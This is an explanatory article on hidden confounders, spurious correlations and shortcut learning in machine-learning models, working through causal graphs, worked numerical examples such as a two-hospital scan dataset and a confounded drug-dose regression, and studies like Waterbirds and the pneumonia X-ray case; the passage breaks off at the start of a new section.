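# Hidden confounders, spurious correlations in learned models, and training data built on causal structure

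## What confounding, spurious correlation and shortcut learning are

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between an input feature and the label that can change from one data source to another. The association does not come from the feature causing the label or from what the label consistently means. Confounding can produce such an association. A confounder is a variable that causes both an input feature and the label, so the two are correlated although neither affects the other. It is hidden if the training data do not record it. A shortcut is a spuriously correlated feature that a trained model relies on, and predictions based on it fail when the correlation changes.

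*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives a standard example. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reduce its training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then misclassifies a cow standing on sand as a camel.

Epidemiologists and economists worry about confounding because they want to know what a treatment or policy does. For prediction alone, a correlation works equally well whatever produced it, as long as it lasts, but that can change when the model is used at a new hospital or on a new website, or after a year has passed. One response is to train on causally structured data, meaning data whose composition follows a causal model of the task.

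### Average loss, environments and groups

The usual way to train a predictor is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given n labelled examples, ERM picks the model f with the smallest average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how far the prediction f(xᵢ) is from the label yᵢ. This average doesn't distinguish features that will keep predicting the label in new data from features that predict it only in the training data.

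An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one website or one period. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) gives formal book reviews and informal tweets as examples of two environments for one classification task. Minimising average loss over the pooled environments assumes that future data will come from the same mixture. Data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). For OOD data, the paper defines the aim as finding the model f that minimises the maximum of Rᵉ(f) over environments e, where Rᵉ(f) is the expected loss of f in e. Because the maximum includes environments that nobody has sampled yet, this aim cannot be achieved without some assumption about what stays fixed. Core features are the input features whose relation to the label stays the same under the shifts considered.

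Average accuracy can hide reliance on a shortcut, which is why researchers also report worst-group accuracy. They sort test examples into groups by label and shortcut value, and take the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds for this purpose by combining photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with water and land backgrounds, mostly the matching ones. Of 4,795 training pictures, 56 showed a waterbird on land. An image network trained with ERM reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. (It had fitted practically every training picture, the rare ones included, so the gap appeared only on new pictures.)

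### Causal models and interventions

Showing that one variable causes another, and is not just correlated with it, requires a model of how the data came about. A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which determines its value from its direct causes and some noise. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a graph of the model, and any such graph with three or more connected variables contains at least one of three basic shapes.

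- In a chain, X → M → Y, one variable acts on another through a third. Rain wets the road and the wet road causes accidents.
- In a fork, X ← C → Y, a common cause acts on two effects. Hot weather raises both ice-cream sales and drownings.
- In a collider, X → E ← Y, two causes share an effect. *Machine Learning*, a lecture note from 2025, uses a house alarm that either a burglary or an earthquake can set off.

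*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020), a paper on training across several data sources, describes how the shapes differ when the middle variable is held fixed. In a chain or a fork, the two ends are correlated, but the correlation disappears once the middle is fixed. For example, among equally hot days, ice-cream sales carry no information about drownings. In a collider, the two ends are independent but become correlated once the middle is fixed. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, for instance, but when the alarm rings, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. Because chains and forks leave the same pattern of dependence in the data, passively observing the three variables can't distinguish them, however much data there is.

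An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes this as replacing the equation that normally produces X with the constant x and leaving every other equation unchanged, so the usual causes of X no longer influence it. Observational data record what happened without intervention, while interventional data are recorded after someone set a variable from outside. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among the cases where X happened to be x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y if someone made X equal to x in every case.

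### Two hospitals and a metal marker

Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest scans to a training set. In hospital A, 80% of the patients are ill, and technicians put a metal marker on 90% of the scans. In hospital B, 20% of the patients are ill, and technicians mark 10% of the scans. Within each hospital, whether a scan gets a marker doesn't depend on whether the patient is ill.

| | Ill, marked | Healthy, marked | Ill, unmarked | Healthy, unmarked |
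|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 720 | 180 | 80 | 20 |
| Hospital B | 20 | 80 | 180 | 720 |
| Pooled | 740 | 260 | 260 | 740 |

In hospital A, 80% of scans come from ill patients, whether or not the scans are marked; in hospital B, 20% do. In the pooled data, 74% of marked scans and 26% of unmarked scans come from ill patients. The hospital is the confounder, the middle of a fork with one arrow to the marker and another to illness. The arrow to illness represents the hospital's mix of patients, not an effect of the hospital on their health. If the files don't record the hospital, the confounder is hidden and only the pooled figures can be calculated.

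The gap between observing and intervening comes down to how the two hospitals are weighted:

P(ill | marked) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

P(ill | do(marked)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

Nine in ten marked scans come from hospital A, so a marker is evidence about which hospital the scan came from, and therefore about whether the patient is ill. If someone put a marker on every scan in both archives, it would no longer carry that evidence, and the chance of illness would be the plain average, 0.50. Removing every marker would also give 0.50, because the marker has no effect on illness.

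The rule "marked means ill" is right 74% of the time on the pooled data, but its worst-group accuracy is zero because it misclassifies every healthy marked scan and every ill unmarked one. A third hospital marks every scan, and 20% of its patients are ill. The rule labels all of its patients ill and is wrong 80% of the time.

The example simplifies a real case. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of scans were labeled as pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new scans from the same two institutions and 0.815 on scans from Indiana.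 Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861 on the two-hospital test. Within each hospital, the network scored only 0.805 and 0.733, so a good part of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart.

The Indiana score is not enough to show that pooling did harm, because networks trained on a single hospital scored even lower there (0.725 and 0.756) and the Indiana set held just 39 pneumonia cases. Zech and colleagues found stronger evidence in a second experiment. They drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each institution and with 5% ill overall, and varied only how the illness was split between the two. When 5% of patients were ill at each institution, the network scored 0.739 on the home institutions and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% were ill at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 at home and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana estimates have wide, overlapping margins of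 error, but the pattern is what a hospital shortcut would produce.

*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) summarises the pneumonia case as reliance on metal tokens in the scans, which is narrower than what Zech and colleagues found. Technicians did place tokens in a hospital-specific way, but a network could also identify the hospital from most small regions of the image, so painting out the tokens would have left plenty of other clues.

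### Other sources of the same symptom

Confounding is one source of spurious correlation between a feature and a label, though writers often use the word for all of them. Other sources include selection, the label causing the feature, and chance.

Selection creates a spurious correlation when the feature and the label both affect whether an example is included in the dataset. Inclusion is then a collider, and the feature and label become correlated among the included examples. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of training data limited to films with at least 100 reviews. For illustration, suppose 400 films are split evenly among excellent horror, poor horror, excellent romantic comedy and poor romantic comedy, and all except the poor horror films have enough reviews. Genre and quality are independent across the 400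 films, but among the 300 that remain, every horror film is excellent, compared with only half of the romantic comedies.

The label can also cause the feature, which is reverse causation for a model that predicts label from feature. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) and which therefore appear in many X-rays with that diagnosis. A network can learn to detect the tube, and it will then miss patients who have just come into the emergency department and have no tube yet. The problem is that the tube depends on what doctors have done so far. Reverse causation alone is not a fault, since the trapped air on the image is also an effect of the condition and is the core feature.

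Ye and colleagues list sampling noise among the sources of spurious correlation, and in small datasets chance can easily produce one. If a dataset has 20 labelled scans and 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each no better than a coin toss, about six of the features will match the label on 16 or more scans. Collecting more data of the same kind fixes this, but it doesn't help in the hospital example, where the figure would still be 74% with two million scans.

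The right way to repair a model depends on these distinctions. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually invariant when changing an irrelevant factor of the input leaves its prediction unchanged, and they prove that the independence condition such a predictor must satisfy depends on the causal structure. If the input causes the label, and a confounder but no selection links the label to the irrelevant factor, the predictions must be independent of that factor. If the label causes the input, as illness causes what a scan shows, the predictions must be independent of the factor among examples with the same label. In the pooled hospital data, a perfect detector of illness would flag 74% of marked scans and 26% of unmarked ones, because those are the proportions that are ill. A penalty that enforced the first condition here would push the two rates together, and so would penalize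 the perfect detector.

A spurious correlation in the data becomes a shortcut only when a model relies on it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, formally distinguishes the attributes that correlate with the label in the training set from those the trained model relies on, which may be only some of them. Counting is enough to find the correlated attributes, but finding the ones the model uses requires testing it, for instance by changing an attribute and checking whether the prediction changes. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, complain that many papers call the shortcut feature itself a "confounder", and ask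 authors to keep that word for the common cause. In the example above, the hospital is the confounder, and the marker is a shortcut if a model uses it.

### Why correlation statistics cannot identify spurious features

Measuring which features correlate with the label is not a reliable way to find the spurious ones. Eisenstein (2022) shows why in *Informativeness and Invariance*, using a toy grammar. Each sentence has a food, a verb phrase with or without negation, and an adjective, as in "the pizza was not too greasy". The label is the sentiment, which depends on the verb phrase and the adjective but not on the food.

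Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 75% of sentences that mention pizza are positive. "Pizza" then correlates with the label, but swapping it for "sushi" in a sentence doesn't change the sentiment. "Delicious" may correlate with the label just as strongly, and swapping it for "disappointing" flips the sentiment. Correlation alone therefore doesn't distinguish the spurious feature, "pizza", from the causal one, "delicious".

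Conversely, a feature can affect the label without correlating with it. Suppose four sentences are equally common: "The food was delicious", "The food was not delicious", "The food was disappointing" and "The food was not disappointing". Half of the four are positive, as are half of those with "delicious" and half of those with "not", so neither word correlates with the label. Yet deleting "not" or replacing the adjective with the other one always reverses the sentiment. A filter that kept only features with zero correlation would therefore wrongly treat both words as harmless.

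Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in language understanding, every simple correlation between a single input feature and the label is spurious. Eisenstein replied that correlation is necessary but far from sufficient for a feature to be spurious in the causal sense, and that identifying the spurious features also requires knowledge of the task. He concedes that the causal view has a gap too. Researchers have long treated negation words as a shortcut for the label "contradiction" in tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but nothing causal or statistical in his toy model distinguishes "not" from "delicious".

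Someone has to decide whether a dependence counts as spurious, and the answer depends on the purpose. Veitch and colleagues say explicitly that this judgement is the analyst's. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background in a Waterbirds picture would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. Anyone who builds training data to prevent shortcut learning has to make this judgement first, at least in part.

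### Four kinds of causally structured training data

The hospital example is enough to define the four kinds.

- **Balanced data** contain each value of the suspect feature equally often with each label, for instance 260 scans from each of the four pooled groups in the table.
- **Multi-environment data** come from several sources with a record of which example came from where, so that a training method can see that the marker's link to illness vanishes inside each hospital.
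- **Counterfactual data** add counterfactual examples, copies in which one chosen factor has changed and the rest has not, such as the same scan with the marker painted out and the diagnosis kept.
- **Interventional data** record what happened after someone set a variable from outside, as when technicians toss a coin for each patient to decide whether the scan gets a marker.

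## How a hidden common cause misleads a predictor when the environment shifts

The metal marker in the hospital example had no effect on illness. But often a feature both affects the label and shares a hidden cause with it. A predictor then learns a mixture of the feature's effect and the correlation created by the hidden cause, and this mixture can have the opposite sign from the effect. A linear model with three variables is enough to show how this happens and why training produces the mixture rather than the effect alone.

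### How the fitted slope goes wrong

Suppose doctors treat a disease with a drug. X is a patient's dose, Y is how well the patient has recovered a month later, and U is how severe the disease was at the start. The records contain X and Y but not U. Take each variable as a deviation from its average, so that all three have mean zero, and let the structural causal model be

X = aU + e

Y = βX + γU + v

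The coefficient a is how much doctors raise the dose for each unit of severity, β is the effect of one unit of dose on recovery, and γ is the effect of one unit of severity on recovery. The noise terms e and v stand for everything else that affects dose and recovery. U, e and v are independent of each other.

Linear regression of Y on X picks the slope with the smallest average squared error, which is Cov(X, Y) / Var(X). Since U and e are independent, the denominator is

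Var(X) = a²·Var(U) + Var(e)

For the numerator, replace Y by its equation. The noise v drops out because it is independent of X, and Cov(X, U) is a·Var(U), so

Cov(X, Y) = β·Var(X) + γ·Cov(X, U) = β·Var(X) + γ·a·Var(U)

Dividing one by the other gives

slope = β + γ·a·Var(U) / (a²·Var(U) + Var(e))

The first term is the effect of the drug. The second is the omitted-variable bias, the part of severity's effect that the regression attributes to the dose because severity is missing from the records. It vanishes if severity has no effect on recovery (γ = 0) or no effect on the dose (a = 0). (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, extend the idea to text, where the missing variable might be an attribute of the writer.)

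Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, computes covariances directly from the causal graph, using a rule that the geneticist Sewall Wright published in 1921. The covariance of X and Y is a sum over every path between them that contains no collider, where each path contributes the product of its coefficients and the variance of the variable where its arrows originate. The path X → Y contributes β·Var(X), and the path X ← U → Y contributes a·γ·Var(U). The fitted slope has the wrong sign when the contribution through U is opposite in sign to the direct one and larger in magnitude.

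Now let β = 1, γ = −3 and a = 1, and let U and e each have variance 1. The drug works, since an extra unit of dose raises recovery by 1, but the fitted slope is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5. In the records, patients on higher doses recover less well because they were sicker to begin with. If the records included severity, a regression on both variables would give the correct coefficients, 1 for dose and −3 for severity.

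### Why training rewards the wrong slope

A predictor with slope b predicts bX. With the numbers above, its error on a patient is

Y − bX = (1 − b)e − (2 + b)U + v

and its average squared error is (1 − b)² + (2 + b)² + Var(v). The last term is the same for every slope, so it can be left out. Slope 1 states the drug's effect correctly and makes the first term zero, but it leaves an error of 9 from severity. Slope −2 cancels severity completely and leaves an error of 9 from the first term. The best slope is halfway between them, at −0.5, with an error of 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5. Training therefore rejects the causal slope, because its error is twice as large.

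The fitted slope combines the effect of the dose with what the dose indicates about how sick the patient was. The dose is real evidence of sickness, and *Causal Machine Learning* calls a model's reliance on such associations "a feature, not a bug", because a model that ignored them without being made to would waste information.

Suppose the hospital now changes how it sets doses, but the drug and the disease work as before, so only a changes. The predictor with slope 1 has an error of 9 for any value of a, and the predictor with slope −0.5 has an error of (1.5a − 3)² + 2.25.

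| How doctors set the dose | Error of slope −0.5 | Error of slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| As in training (a = 1) | 4.5 | 9 |
| More strongly by severity (a = 2) | 2.25 | 9 |
| Without regard to severity (a = 0) | 11.25 | 9 |
| Less for sicker patients (a = −1) | 22.5 | 9 |

The confounded predictor is more accurate than the causal slope as long as a, the strength of the link between severity and dose, stays between about 0.27 and 3.73. A stronger link can even reduce its error, because the dose then carries more information about severity. If the link disappears, the confounded predictor does worse than the causal slope. A test set from the original hospital would not reveal this, because the confounded predictor has half the causal slope's error there.

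The error can also grow without limit. If someone assigned doses at random with variance s², slope −0.5 would have an error of 9 + 2.25s², while the error of slope 1 would stay at 9. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) states that, in linear causal models, least squares predicts best on the training distribution, but its error can be arbitrarily high after an intervention on the features. The causal coefficients minimise the worst-case error over all interventions on the features, but usually predict less well on the training distribution.

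### Two models that fit the same records

We cannot tell from dose and recovery alone that the slope of −0.5 is wrong. We can see why by leaving out v again and comparing the model so far with one that has no confounder.

| | With a confounder | Without a confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | X = U + e | X = noise of variance 2 |
| Recovery | Y = X − 3U | Y = −0.5X + noise of variance 4.5 |
| Var(X) | 2 | 2 |
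| Var(Y) | 5 | 5 |
| Cov(X, Y) | −1 | −1 |
| Effect of one more unit of dose | +1 | −0.5 |

If U and all the noise terms are normally distributed, the means, variances and covariance fix the whole joint distribution of X and Y. The two models then produce indistinguishable data, yet raising the dose helps patients under one and harms them under the other. With a million patients, the fitted slope would be −0.5 with a standard error of 0.0015 in both cases. More data of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't show which model is right. Pearl shows more generally that when the unrecorded influences on X and Y are correlated, regression recovers the sum of the causal effect and a term for that correlation, and the data don't determine how to split the sum.

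The Gaussian assumption matters for this pair of models. Suppose U and e were coin tosses worth +1 or −1. Under the model with a confounder, every patient with a dose of 2 would have a recovery of exactly −1, while patients with a dose of 0 would have either −3 or 3. Noise that is independent of dose can't be absent at one dose and large at another, so the data would rule out the second model as written. They still wouldn't rule out every model without a confounder, because any joint distribution can come from a process that first draws X and then draws Y from P(Y | X). The shape of the data therefore helps only if we assume the form of the equations.

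Randomising the dose would distinguish the two models, because the slope in the new records would be 1 under one and −0.5 under the other.

### Several features and no record of the environment

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that it is impossible to learn from pooled examples alone which features have a stable relation to the label, and so which to keep. They count the label's direct causes as its invariant features, because the label's distribution given those causes stays the same under any intervention that doesn't act on the label itself.

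Their example has two yes-or-no features, X₁ and X₂, and two environments of equal size. In process A, X₁ is a fair coin toss and causes the label, which matches it 75% of the time. The label causes X₂, and how often the two match depends on the environment. In process B, X₁ and X₂ swap roles.

| | X₁ matches the label | X₂ matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Process A, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
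| Process A, environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Process A, pooled | 75% | 85% |
| Process B, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Process B, environment 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Process B, pooled | 75% | 85% |

The pooled rows are identical, and so are the full joint distributions. For instance, both features match the label in 63.75% of examples under either process. A learner that sees only pooled examples will therefore produce the same model in both cases, which is wrong for process B if it relies on X₁ and wrong for process A if it relies on X₂. If the examples are marked by environment, the invariant feature is easy to identify because its match rate stays the same across environments.

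The theorem extends this to any distribution that a process of this kind generates. A second process always exists that yields the same pooled data but has a different set of invariant features, including at least one that was spurious in the first. The result applies beyond confounding, since in the example the label itself causes the spurious feature. It covers any attempt to find stable features without knowing which environment each data point came from.

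Lin and colleagues also ran the two processes on images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. In one dataset, the digit's shape was the invariant feature and its colour was the spurious one; in the other, the roles were reversed. In the test images, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Test accuracy, shape invariant | Test accuracy, colour invariant |
|---|---|---|
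| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which infers the environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, which is given the environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the invariant feature only | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model, reached about 86% training accuracy on both datasets. It relied on colour in both because colour matched the label more often than shape did. This badly hurt its performance in the first dataset, where colour was the spurious feature, but was fairly harmless in the second, where colour was the right feature. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) uses an ordinary model to guess the environments, assuming that this model has relied mainly on the spurious feature. That assumption held in the first dataset but not in the second, where EIIL relied on shape instead. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features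 on which one classifier is best in every environment, did well on both because it had the environment labels.

A method that works without environment labels relies on some assumption about what spurious features look like, and a benchmark that satisfies the assumption will make the method look more general than it is. Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state these assumptions. As an alternative, they suggest inferring the environments from information that often comes with the data, such as the time or place of each record. For this to work, the extra variable must separate examples in which the spurious relation differs.

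### Which distributions move when the hidden cause shifts

In the cases so far, the link between the hidden cause and the feature has changed. The distribution of the hidden cause, P(U), can also differ between environments, and the consequences depend on which variables U affects. The change an observer sees is called covariate shift when the distribution of the input, P(X), changes; label shift when P(Y) changes; and concept shift when P(Y | X) changes, so that the same input calls for a different prediction. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) compares three causal graphs.

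| Graph | P(X) | P(Y) | P(Y given X) | P(X given Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U → Y → X | moves | moves | moves | fixed |
| U → X → Y | moves | moves | fixed | moves |
| U → X and U → Y | moves | moves | moves | moves |

An epidemic illustrates the graph U → Y → X. The epidemic (U) affects who is ill (Y), and illness affects the result of a test (X). Suppose the test is positive for 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people. If half the population is ill, someone who tests positive has a 90% chance of being ill. If only a tenth is ill, the chance is 50%. P(Y | X) changes even though there is no confounder. The test's error rates stay the same, so anyone who knows the new rate of illness can correct the predictions.

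In the chain U → X → Y, let U be the season, X icy roads and Y accidents. Suppose there is an accident on 30% of icy mornings and 10% of other mornings. If the share of icy mornings falls from 50% to 10%, the share of mornings with an accident falls from 20% to 12%, but the risk on an icy morning is still 30%. A model that has learned the risk for each road condition therefore needs no correction, provided the season affects accidents only through ice. Winter mornings are also dark, and if darkness causes accidents too, the season is a common cause of ice and accidents.

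When U causes both, P(Y | X) is an average over the values of U. Prashant and Ribeiro (2024), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, build on this identity, which for a U with separate values is

P(Y | X = x) = Σᵤ P(Y | X = x, U = u) · P(U = u | X = x)

When P(U) shifts, the first factor on the right stays the same, but the second changes because, by Bayes' rule, it depends on how common each value of U is. In the two-hospital example, hospital A supplied half of the scans and 90% of the marked ones. If its share of the scans drops to 20%, its share of the marked scans drops to 69%, even though nothing changes within either hospital. In the pooled data, the proportion of scans with a marker falls from 50% to 26%, and the proportion of ill patients falls from 50% to 32%. The chance that a marked scan comes from an ill patient falls from 74%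 to 62%, and the chance that an ill patient's scan has a marker falls from 74% to 50%.

This matters because each standard correction assumes that one of the two conditional distributions stays fixed. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (2022) explains that the usual ways of adapting a model to a new distribution assume the change is in either the inputs or the labels. A method that assumes P(Y | X) is fixed fails in the first and third graphs, and one that assumes P(X | Y) is fixed fails in the second and third, so both fail only in the third. Label, covariate and concept shift can all appear together in the epidemic example as well, so finding all three in a dataset isn't evidence of a confounder. Even if all four distributions change, two unrelated changes could be responsible.

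The same problem arises in more specific settings. *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (2024) examines when unlabelled examples from the new environment can still help, using a linear causal model in which confounding produces both covariate shift and concept shift. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) deals with models that learn to copy an expert's actions. Robust imitation methods handle situations missing from the demonstrations, but they assume that the distribution of actions given what the model observes is the same across environments. A hidden confounder breaks that assumption even when demonstrations are plentiful.

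In the third graph, the joint distribution of X and Y for each value of U stays fixed, but using it directly requires a record of U. Without that record, comparing environments can still give hints about what is hidden. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) considers a variable X with an observed cause W and a hidden cause. If the hidden cause shifts, P(X | W) changes between environments while P(W) stays the same. If the data are also subject to selection, both generally change. Pooling the data would hide this difference.

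### When a confounded feature is harmless

Low air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm, so a barometer can predict storms even though moving its needle by hand wouldn't cause one. The prediction remains reliable because the link from pressure to needle is physical and people seldom tamper with it. In general, relying on a confounded feature doesn't harm prediction as long as the hidden cause keeps the same distribution and the same links to the feature and the label, and nobody starts setting the feature for other reasons.

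Treating the predictor as advice can cause harm. A hospital that mistook the slope of −0.5 for the drug's effect would lower its doses, and its patients would recover less well. The hospital would also change how doses depend on severity, and so change the relation between dose and recovery that the predictor relies on.

Predictors can also do well with features that don't cause the label. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) discusses a well-known model by Steve Horvath that estimates people's chronological age from chemical marks on their DNA. These marks are an effect of chronological age, not a cause of it. The model has performed remarkably well on people from outside studies, though less well on some ethnic groups absent from its training data. Paul and colleagues warn against treating even a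 stable association of this kind as evidence about what causes ageing.

Some shifts favour the confounded predictor over the causal one. Suppose sicker patients arrive, so that average severity rises by m, and doctors respond to severity as before. If neither predictor is refitted, the error of the confounded slope, −0.5, becomes 4.5 + 2.25m², and that of the causal slope, 1, becomes 9 + 9m². The causal slope has the larger error at every m because it takes no account of severity. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example, in which the true causal effect predicts less well than least squares however far the hidden variable moves. But if the variance of severity instead fell below a third of its original value, the causal slope would predict better.

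The confounded predictor can also do better under small interventions on the feature. In another of their examples, the feature is X = A + H + noise and the target is Y = X + 2H + noise. H is hidden, A is +1 or −1 and could mark two batches of an experiment, and H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal slope is 1, and least squares gives about 1.67. If the test data replace A with a constant shift of 1.8, the expected squared error works out to 4.66 for least squares and 5 for the causal slope. Least squares has the larger error only when the shift exceeds 2.

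Their own method, anchor regression, chooses a slope between the two. It splits the prediction error into the part that A can predict and the remainder, and gives the first part extra weight. With a weight of 5, the slope in this example is about 1.29, and its error at a shift of 1.8 is 4.28. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this slope has the smallest worst-case error over all shifts of X up to √5, or about 2.24. A larger weight protects against larger shifts but reduces accuracy when the shift is small, so choosing the weight requires guessing how far future data will shift.

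## Why training favours a shortcut even when the real signal is available

In the dose example, the confounded slope had the lower training error because the dose carried information about severity that the model could not get elsewhere. In many image tasks, though, the core feature fully determines the label. The label of a Waterbirds picture depends only on the bird, so a model that ignored the background would make no errors. Networks trained with ERM still use the background, because many different models fit such data perfectly and training picks ones that rely on it.

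### One core feature and one shortcut

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let every training input be x = y·(a, b), where the first number is the core feature and the second is the shortcut. Both match the label in every example. A linear model with weights w predicts the sign of w·x. The example's margin is y(w·x), which is positive if the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence. The logistic loss on the example is ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x))).

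Each step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of y·x to the weights, averaged over the examples. Since y² = 1, y·x equals (a, b) for every example, so weights that start at zero always point along (a, b). The loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so their length never settles. Their direction is the maximum-margin direction, meaning that a weight vector of length 1 pointing this way makes the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on logistic loss converges to the maximum-margin direction whenever a linear model can separate the classes.

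Now take a new example with the shortcut flipped, x = y·(a, −b). Its margin is proportional to

(a, b)·(a, −b) = a² − b²

With a = 1 and b = 2 this is −3, so the model misclassifies the new example. With several shortcuts, each flipped shortcut subtracts the square of its value and each unflipped one adds it. The weights (1, 0) would have fitted the training data just as well and classified the new example correctly. But the maximum-margin direction is the one that reaches a given margin with the shortest weights, and a margin of 1 requires weights of length 0.45 along (1, 2) and of length 1 along (1, 0).

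### One counterexample, and why it takes so long to work

Adding a single training example with the shortcut flipped is enough to remove the shortcut from the maximum-margin solution, even if there are a million ordinary examples. The margin is w₁ + 2w₂ on the ordinary examples and w₁ − 2w₂ on the new one, so the smaller of the two is w₁ − 2|w₂|. For weights of length 1, this is largest at w₂ = 0, so the maximum-margin direction becomes (1, 0).

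Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) start from a dataset of four points that stand for cows and camels on grass and sand in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They ask why real classifiers still rely on the background when the animal's shape is fully informative. They trace the failure to two kinds of skew in the data, statistical and geometric.

The statistical skew matters because training stops after a finite number of steps. Suppose there are 99 ordinary examples and one flipped one, and each step has size 0.1. After the first step, the model classifies the 99 correctly and the flipped one wrongly. Because the flipped example is only one of the hundred averaged in the loss, it has little influence on the weights until the losses on the others have become tiny. The model needs about 1,400 steps to classify it correctly. With one flipped example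 in a thousand, it needs more than ten times as many. In the 99-to-1 case, the shortcut's weight eventually settles near ln(99)/4, or 1.15, while the core weight grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. After a million steps, the shortcut's weight is still about 12% of the core weight.

Slow convergence can't fully explain why models rely on shortcuts, because even the maximum-margin classifier can fail. Nagarajan and colleagues used it to separate handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, given a high-dimensional representation of each image plus one number for background colour. In the test data they reversed the link between colour and label. The stronger the link had been in training, the lower the test accuracy, although the digits alone were enough to separate the training classes.

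### Memorising the counterexamples

The two-number example contains only the core feature and the shortcut. A photograph has thousands of other details, which a model can use to fit a rare picture individually. Suppose that the flipped training example is y·(1, −2, 4), where the third number is a peculiarity of that one picture and is zero in every other picture. The maximum-margin direction becomes (1, 1, 1), so the model memorises the counterexample and keeps the shortcut. Weights of (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) give every training example a margin of exactly 1, but a new flipped example, which lacks the peculiarity, has a margin of −⅓. The core-only weights (1, 0, 0) would also give every training example a margin of 1, but they are longer (1 against 0.58).

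Memorising the counterexamples takes more total weight as their number grows. With k counterexamples, each with its own peculiarity of size 4, a new flipped example has a margin of (k − 3)/(k + 5), so the model needs at least four to classify new ones correctly.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found this pattern in image classifiers. One task was to tell blond from non-blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. They weighted the loss so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally, and varied the width of the network. The narrowest network could not fit all the training pictures, and its worst-group error was 12.4% in training and 25.6% on new pictures. The widest networks made no training errors, but their worst-group error on new pictures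 was above 60%. On average over all pictures, the wide networks did better. Weighting did not prevent the high worst-group error because the maximum-margin direction depends on which examples are in the data, not on their weights.

They attribute this to large models' tendency to learn the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. In their simulations the core feature was noisy, so a model that relied on it had to memorise every example where the noise was misleading, while a model that relied on the cleaner shortcut had to memorise only the minority examples. This does not fully explain the result on tasks like hair colour, where the core feature is nearly perfect.

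In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave a linear model a core feature that always equalled the label, a shortcut that matched it 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and 298 noise features. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly. On test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, and 50,000 passes over the training data did not bring it above chance. This failure doesn't require an oversized model, since the model had fewer weights than training examples. They also proved that the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the counterexamples (training examples where the shortcut doesn't match the label) are few enough, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise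 dimensions. The model can use noise to fit the counterexamples because adding up their noise gives weights that raise the counterexamples' margins in proportion to the number of dimensions d, while the disturbance to the other examples' margins grows only as √d.

### What makes a feature attractive

In these derivations the shortcut wins because it is numerically larger. Experiments since 2020 have looked for the equivalent of size in real inputs.

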